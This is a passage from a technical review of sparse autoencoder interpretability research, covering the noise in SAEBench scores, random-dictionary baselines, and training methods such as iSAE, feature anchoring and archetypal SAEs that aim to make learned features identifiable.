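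Even the better tests have trouble detecting small differences. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested groups each training step sampled, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that exceeded seed and checkpoint noise: four reconstruction measures, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL's main score. On many of the rest, the best variant was different for each training seed. The four variants may have been almost equally good, in which case these results wouldn't show a flaw in the tests.

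The rankings also disagreed with one another. Across all the informative measures, the average rank correlation was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Chanin cites a correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing with one latent and with ten as an example of a contradiction. This example is weak because two unrelated rankings of four items have a correlation that low or lower 37.5% of the time.

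The same problem affects a test of whether SCR remains valid on other planted data. SCR's rank correlation with GT-MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model, but three of the variants, including the two that gave these extremes, had only five trained SAEs each. With five items, the rank correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5.

### What the audit counts as quality

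The validity test is partly circular, because its two measures of true quality, GT-MCC and F1 against the best-correlated planted feature, both compare single latents with single planted features. Suppose an SAE splits a planted feature evenly over four latents that never fire on anything else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.4, although the four together detect the feature perfectly. A benchmark that gave this SAE a perfect score would appear less valid. The audit therefore tests whether sparse probing agrees with one-to-one recovery, but not whether one-to-one recovery is the right standard.

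Part of the agreement may also arise because GT-MCC and sparse probing both tolerate latents that fire too often. Chanin suggests that sparse probing tracks GT-MCC better than it tracks F1 partly because a probe can choose its own threshold for such a latent. Probing can also be nearly perfect when an SAE's atoms are quite poor. Probes using 16 latents identified single planted features with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' GT-MCC never exceeded 0.79.

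Sparse probing can't detect poor atoms because it uses only the encoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the atoms of a public SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. Sparse probing scored 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it. The scores for sae-probes (0.881) and automated interpretation (0.790) didn't change, but RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR from 0.21 to zero. The tests that are easiest to recommend for their low noise therefore provide no evidence about the directions that people use to steer a model.

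Agreement with planted factors may be the wrong criterion for someone who only needs an intervention to work. If the goal is to remove gender bias from a classifier, SCR measures that directly, although it is noisy and limited to the two datasets in the benchmark. A high score is misleading if taken as a sign that the SAE has found the model's own features.

The audit's five seeds change the sampling and the probes but not the SAE. Low noise across these seeds means that another researcher would get the same score for the same SAE, not that a retrained SAE would contain the same latents.

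### Random dictionaries on real models

A score is easier to interpret if we know what a dictionary without learned features would get. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of partly random SAE on Gemma-2-2b and Llama 3 8B, using the same data and settings as for ordinary SAEs:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom may move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.
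- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when latents fire are random. The thresholds and the atoms learn.

The SAEs had 73,728 latents on Gemma and 131,072 on Llama. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds. The frozen decoder results are for the version whose random atoms follow the covariance of the activations.

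| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In a single run on 200 latents per SAE, the automated interpretation score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some latents in these partly random SAEs had abstract descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

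Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current scores can't show that features are meaningful. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, so the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL score from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines perform as well as the trained SAEs.

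RAVEL also has a high floor, because an edit that changes nothing fails at the intended change but preserves everything else, and so should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama failed to train and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. On Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma, all the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than changing nothing, so a baseline that matches them shows little. The comparison is informative on layer 12 of Gemma, where freezing the decoder removed most of the advantage over changing nothing, and only the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder did about as well as the fully trained one.

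The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because its atoms can move partway toward true features. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction, so an atom that starts perpendicular to a true feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 random atoms in Gemma's 2304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.10. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of some atom being able to align fully with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this doesn't exclude partial alignment, which may be enough for editing. When they raised the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, the possible component shrank to 0.31 and the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68.

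Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn. Probing and automated interpretation depend only on the encoder, so their high scores with random atoms are less surprising. Like the results with shuffled atoms, these scores show that the two tests don't distinguish a good decoder from a bad one. Freezing the encoder is the more demanding comparison for these tests, and it produced larger gaps.

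Chanin's audit includes a baseline with nothing learned except a single threshold, which he set so that the usual number of latents was active. It scored below the real SAE on all six tests:

| Test | Public SAE | Random encoder and atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 |
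| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.002 |

So the tests can distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, although the difference for TPP is only about one and a half times its noise. But in sparse probing, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the random projections reach 0.74 and so achieve about two thirds of the SAE's gain. This is probably because, as Korznikov and colleagues say, some of the tens of thousands of latents will line up with a concept by chance. Someone who saw only the 0.74 could mistake an arbitrary dictionary for a weak but meaningful one.

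Both studies imply that a probing or interpretability score should appear next to a random baseline's score, and that only the difference counts as evidence of learning. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training all three of their baselines alongside any new design, with several seeds, and measuring the gap separately for each test. This makes usefulness scores easier to interpret, but they still don't test recovery, because a dictionary of mixed or absorbed features could beat every random baseline.

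Agreement between training runs would separate these dictionaries more clearly, although this is based on a calculation, not a reported result. Two frozen decoders with different random atoms would have a PW-MCC of about 0.10 at most on Gemma. Two soft-frozen atoms with unrelated starting points would have a cosine of only about 0.36 even if both runs had learned exactly the same component. Ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of about 0.8, which is far above chance even allowing for that model's fewer dimensions. A random dictionary can therefore score 0.88 for interpretability and still fail a comparison between seeds, provided that the seeds also change the starting atoms. If both runs start from the same frozen atoms, their PW-MCC is 1 before training begins.

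## Can training be changed so that the features become identifiable?

Researchers try to make features identifiable by adding training constraints that rule out some of the competing solutions. A constraint brings the learned features closer to the true ones only if the true features satisfy it. Otherwise, it can make every training run converge on the same wrong features.

### Three changes to the TopK SAE

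Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability of TopK SAEs to three properties and change each of them.

The first change is to adopt AbsTopK, an existing design that keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. One latent can then represent both a direction and its opposite, so the dictionary does not need pairs of opposite atoms.

However, allowing signed latents also removes a constraint. In the earlier example with "French" along (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0, 1), the atoms (1, 1) and (1, −1) can represent pure legal text only if the second latent is negative. Requiring non-negative latents therefore rules out this wrong dictionary. If the true factors are never negative, AbsTopK discards information that could help identify them.

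The next change is a penalty on atoms that overlap:

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (dᵢᵀdⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j in S.

This equals the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1, the measure of conditioning described earlier. For each input, S contains the 2k latents with the largest absolute values before the encoder cuts the code down to k latents. It therefore includes the active latents and the k that came closest to being selected.

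Finally, a multistep encoder replaces the single weighted sum. It starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← AbsTopK(Uz + W(x − b))

five times, where U is a learned K × K matrix. The first step is an ordinary encoder. In the later steps, U lets active latents raise or lower the others, which can correct for overlap between atoms. Nelson and colleagues call the SAE with signed latents and the penalty iSAE, and the version with all three changes iSAE-ME.

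Training on Pythia-160M took about five hours with all three changes, compared with about four for TopK. Nelson and colleagues write that the changes scale extremely well, but they tested them only on SAEs with 4096 latents. If U is a full matrix, as the formula suggests, it has 17 million entries at that size and would have 17 billion in an SAE with 131,072 latents, more than twice the number of parameters in Llama 3 8B.

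### Near-perfect agreement on planted factors

The synthetic data had 4096 planted factors in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4096 latents. In the i.i.d. case the planted directions were independent and random. In the mixture case they came in clusters, so some overlapped strongly. The table compares separate runs by the average cosine of their matched atoms and the overlap of their active latents.

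| SAE | i.i.d.: error | Atom cosine | Code overlap | Mixture: error | Atom cosine | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.357 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.303 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.319 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.040 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from signed latents for the i.i.d. atoms and from the multistep encoder for the codes. The penalty made no difference there, because random atoms in 768 dimensions are already well separated.

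The comparison with TopK is not quite fair. The planted factors had Gaussian strengths, so each was negative as often as positive. A non-negative SAE would need 8192 latents to represent both the positive and negative values of every factor, but TopK had only 4096. The result shows that signed latents help when the factors are signed, but a concept such as "French" may have no negative values.

Nelson and colleagues compared the runs with each other, not with the planted directions. This hardly matters for iSAE-ME in the i.i.d. case, because the data contain no noise, the SAE has exactly one latent per factor, and the uniqueness theorems imply that an exact sparse fit must be the planted one. The fit here has an error of 0.001, so it isn't exact, but a wrong dictionary is very unlikely to fit this well and recur in every run.

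In the mixture case, the penalty may have made the features more repeatable but less like the planted ones. It raised both measures of agreement, but the overlap R fell from 0.229 to 0.095, slightly below the value for independent random atoms, even though the planted atoms were clustered. The iSAE-ME, trained with the same penalty, had a much lower reconstruction error and an R of 0.230. Its dictionary is probably closer to the planted one, which suggests that the penalty pushed the iSAE's atoms too far apart. Comparing the learned atoms with the planted directions would settle the question.

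### A different order on real activations

The ranking changed on activations from Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2:

| SAE | Pythia: error | Atom cosine | Code overlap | DINOv2: error | Atom cosine | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
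| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

On Pythia, signed latents alone gave the best agreement. Two runs shared about 31 of their 40 active latents, compared with 23 for TopK. The penalty reduced this to about 28 and the multistep encoder to 22. On DINOv2, the penalty improved agreement between the codes, but the multistep encoder again gave the lowest agreement.

Nelson and colleagues' abstract describes iSAE as having lower reconstruction error and improved stability. No version had both on real data, at least by these measures. AbsTopK and iSAE were more stable than TopK but had higher reconstruction error, while iSAE-ME had the lowest error but the least agreement between runs. On Pythia, however, the codes of two iSAE-ME runs differed less than those of two TopK runs (0.30 against 0.49, relative to the codes' length). The latents on which the iSAE-ME runs disagreed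 must therefore have been mostly weak ones.

The penalty improved the dictionary as intended. When orthogonal matching pursuit computed the codes on Pythia in place of the encoder, the overlap between runs rose from 0.40 for AbsTopK to 0.47 for iSAE. With the iSAE's own encoder, the overlap fell.

These results are consistent with the theorem that low error and a well-conditioned dictionary lead to agreement, because even iSAE-ME's error on Pythia is far above the theorem's limit. But the experiments show that above that limit, lower error doesn't always bring closer agreement, so the near-perfect synthetic result can't be extrapolated to language models.

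Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, because an encoder that reconstructs this well is evidently expressive enough. They also acknowledge that 4096 latents may be too few. Alternatively, the activations may have no single best description as sums of 40 directions. In that case, a more flexible encoder would have more ways to fit them equally well, and better optimisation would not make the runs agree. Comparing the losses of runs that disagree would help test this, because equal losses would suggest that the objective allows several equally good solutions.

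The gains in agreement brought no clear benefit on SAEBench. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, Pythia's prediction loss was 3.97 for TopK, 4.00 for AbsTopK and iSAE, and 3.91 for iSAE-ME. Sparse probing accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four. TPP ranged from 0.031 to 0.044, well within the noise that Chanin measured for this test on Gemma. SCR fell from 0.38 for TopK to 0.33 for AbsTopK, 0.35 for iSAE and 0.29 for iSAE-ME. Nelson and colleagues point out that SCR switches latents off by setting them to zero, which may favour TopK because zero means "absent" only if latents can't be negative. Given SCR's other problems, the drop is weak evidence that the other three methods are really worse than TopK.

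### Supplying some of the answers

Tang and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by giving the SAE some of the true directions. Their method, feature anchoring, assigns each known direction, or anchor, to one latent and penalizes the squared distances from the anchor to that latent's encoder weights and to its atom. The remaining latents train as usual.

They tested anchoring on their Linear Representation Bench, the dataset with 1000 planted factors described earlier. An optimisation procedure spreads the planted directions until no two have a cosine above 0.1, and the factors fire independently. The data satisfy most of their theory's assumptions but contain no hierarchies, so they can't be used to test whether anchoring prevents absorption. The SAEs received 100 of the 1000 directions as anchors.

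The recovery score covers all 1000 factors, including the 100 that the SAE was given. The last column excludes these 100 anchors, assuming they all counted as recovered. If some didn't, the true figure for the other 900 is higher.

| SAE | Recovery without anchors | With anchors | Other 900 factors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 88.2% |
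| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 85.9% |

Anchoring therefore seems to help the SAE find directions it wasn't given, but only by one to three percentage points. The effect was much larger for JumpReLU in a sparser version of the data, with about five active factors per input, where recovery rose from 12% to 75%. The 100 anchors could account for at most nine points of that increase. ReLU SAEs with anchors recovered nothing in the main test, so the penalty was too weak to keep even the anchored latents aligned with their anchors.

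A separate table lists recovery of up to 100% for anchored ReLU SAEs, but its figures can't be right. Recovery of 100% with 800 factors would mean that every factor had a match above the cut-off. Tang and colleagues typically set the cut-off at 0.9 or 0.95, but the average best match was 0.44. For 1000 factors, the table gives 85.5%, whereas the main results give zero.

Choosing the right number of active latents helped more than anchoring. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents recovered all the factors without any anchors. With 128, it recovered 86.7% without anchors and 88.0% with them.

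For real data, Tang and colleagues used image embeddings from the vision-language model CLIP. They treated the average embedding of all images in a class as that class's true direction, and used 30 of these averages as anchors. Recovery for TopK rose from zero to 24%, and the average best match rose from 0.52 to 0.85. The anchors cover only 3% of the 1000 classes, so the gain extends well beyond them.

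Similarity between the classes may explain part of it. The averages of two dog breeds have much in common, and all the averages share whatever is typical of photographs. One anchored atom could therefore count as a match for several classes, since the score doesn't require one-to-one matching.

Anchors can make features more accurate because they add information that the activations alone don't provide, but that information can be wrong. If most photographs of a fish show someone holding it, the class average also includes the person, and every run will learn that mixture. Tang and colleagues report recovery and the number of active latents, but not how much anchoring worsens reconstruction or improves agreement between runs.

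### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a much simpler penalty, the sum of all squared weights. The atoms have unit length, so in practice the penalty acts only on the encoder. Among solutions that reconstruct equally well, it favours those with small encoder weights. It also removes latents that lower the rest of the loss by less than their weights add in penalty.

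The experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-70M with three random seeds per setting. Under the strict matching rule of Paulo and Belrose, the share of live latents that recurred across runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the latents collapsed during training. With 40 active latents per input, 1,699 survived. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

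The unregularised SAEs were also unusually unstable. Paulo and Belrose applied the same rule to Pythia-160M SAEs with twice as many latents and found that 42% of the latents were shared. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a poor training setup.

Agreement usually rises when an SAE has fewer latents, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that this explains much of the penalty's benefit. They didn't train an unregularised SAE with about 1,700 latents, which would show whether the penalty does anything more. They also had no planted factors to compare the learned features with. Features that survive the penalty may be the best supported, but a rare concept can be real and still contribute too little to keep its latent.

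Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering by adding a latent's atom to Pythia's activations while it generated text. A language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% for the unregularised SAE and 13.0% for the regularised one, but the two samples aren't equivalent. The test included only latents with valid descriptions, which all 300 latents sampled from the unregularised SAE had, compared with 185 of 300 from the regularised one. If the other 115 counted as failures, the regularised rate would be 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance.

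### Keeping atoms close to the data

An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every atom to be a weighted average of real activations:

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

The atoms then lie in the convex hull of the activations, the smallest convex region that contains them all. This rules out dictionaries whose atoms point in directions that no input resembles. A relaxed version lets the atoms move slightly outside the hull.

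In the study by Fel and colleagues, standard TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 had an average atom cosine of only about 0.5 between runs, compared with 0.84 in the study by Nelson and colleagues. Training details and SAE size can evidently matter as much as design. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs are about as stable as classical dictionary learning methods, and that the relaxed version reconstructs as well as standard SAEs. They also report better results on two tests with known answers, which give better evidence of correctness than agreement between runs does. One tests whether the atoms match the directions a classifier uses for its classes, and the other tests whether the SAE can separate artificial mixtures of images.

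But the constraint can exclude true features. In the earlier example of absorption, every S word has activation p except "short", which has p + c. Any average of these activations contains at least as much p as c, so no atom in the hull can point along c alone. The closest available direction is (p + c)/√2, which is the absorbed atom. An archetypal SAE would learn it in every run, and the relaxed version could correct it only slightly. The same applies to any specific concept that never occurs without a more general one.

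### Learning from differences between inputs

Unlike averaging, subtraction can isolate c. The activation of "short" minus that of another S word is (p + c) − p = c, because everything the two inputs share cancels. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies this idea by training an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of paired inputs. The inputs in a pair may differ in several unknown concepts, and sparsity favours explaining each difference with as few concept changes as possible. Under the paper's assumptions, this identifies the directions of the changing concepts up to permutation and scaling.

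The paper also shows why a weaker guarantee would not be enough for steering. Let T be the matrix of true directions, so that an activation is x = Ty, and suppose the learned directions are identified only up to a linear map L, which makes them the columns of TL. Adding the i-th learned direction to the activation gives

x + TLeᵢ = T(y + Leᵢ),

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This changes every factor for which the i-th column of L has a nonzero entry. If the learned directions are "French plus legal" and "French minus legal", steering with either one changes both concepts. Only if each column of L has a single nonzero entry does each direction change one concept. Undoing a general L would require pairs that differ in exactly one concept, for every concept, and such pairs are hard to collect.

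This guarantee concerns the true concepts, while the theorem of Nelson and colleagues concerns only agreement between runs. But it requires someone to supply suitable pairs. Training can't recover a concept that never differs within a pair or separate two concepts that always change together.

In the grammar study described earlier, however, steering with these autoencoders was less selective than steering with TopK latents, so on those models the guarantee did not produce directions that change one concept at a time.
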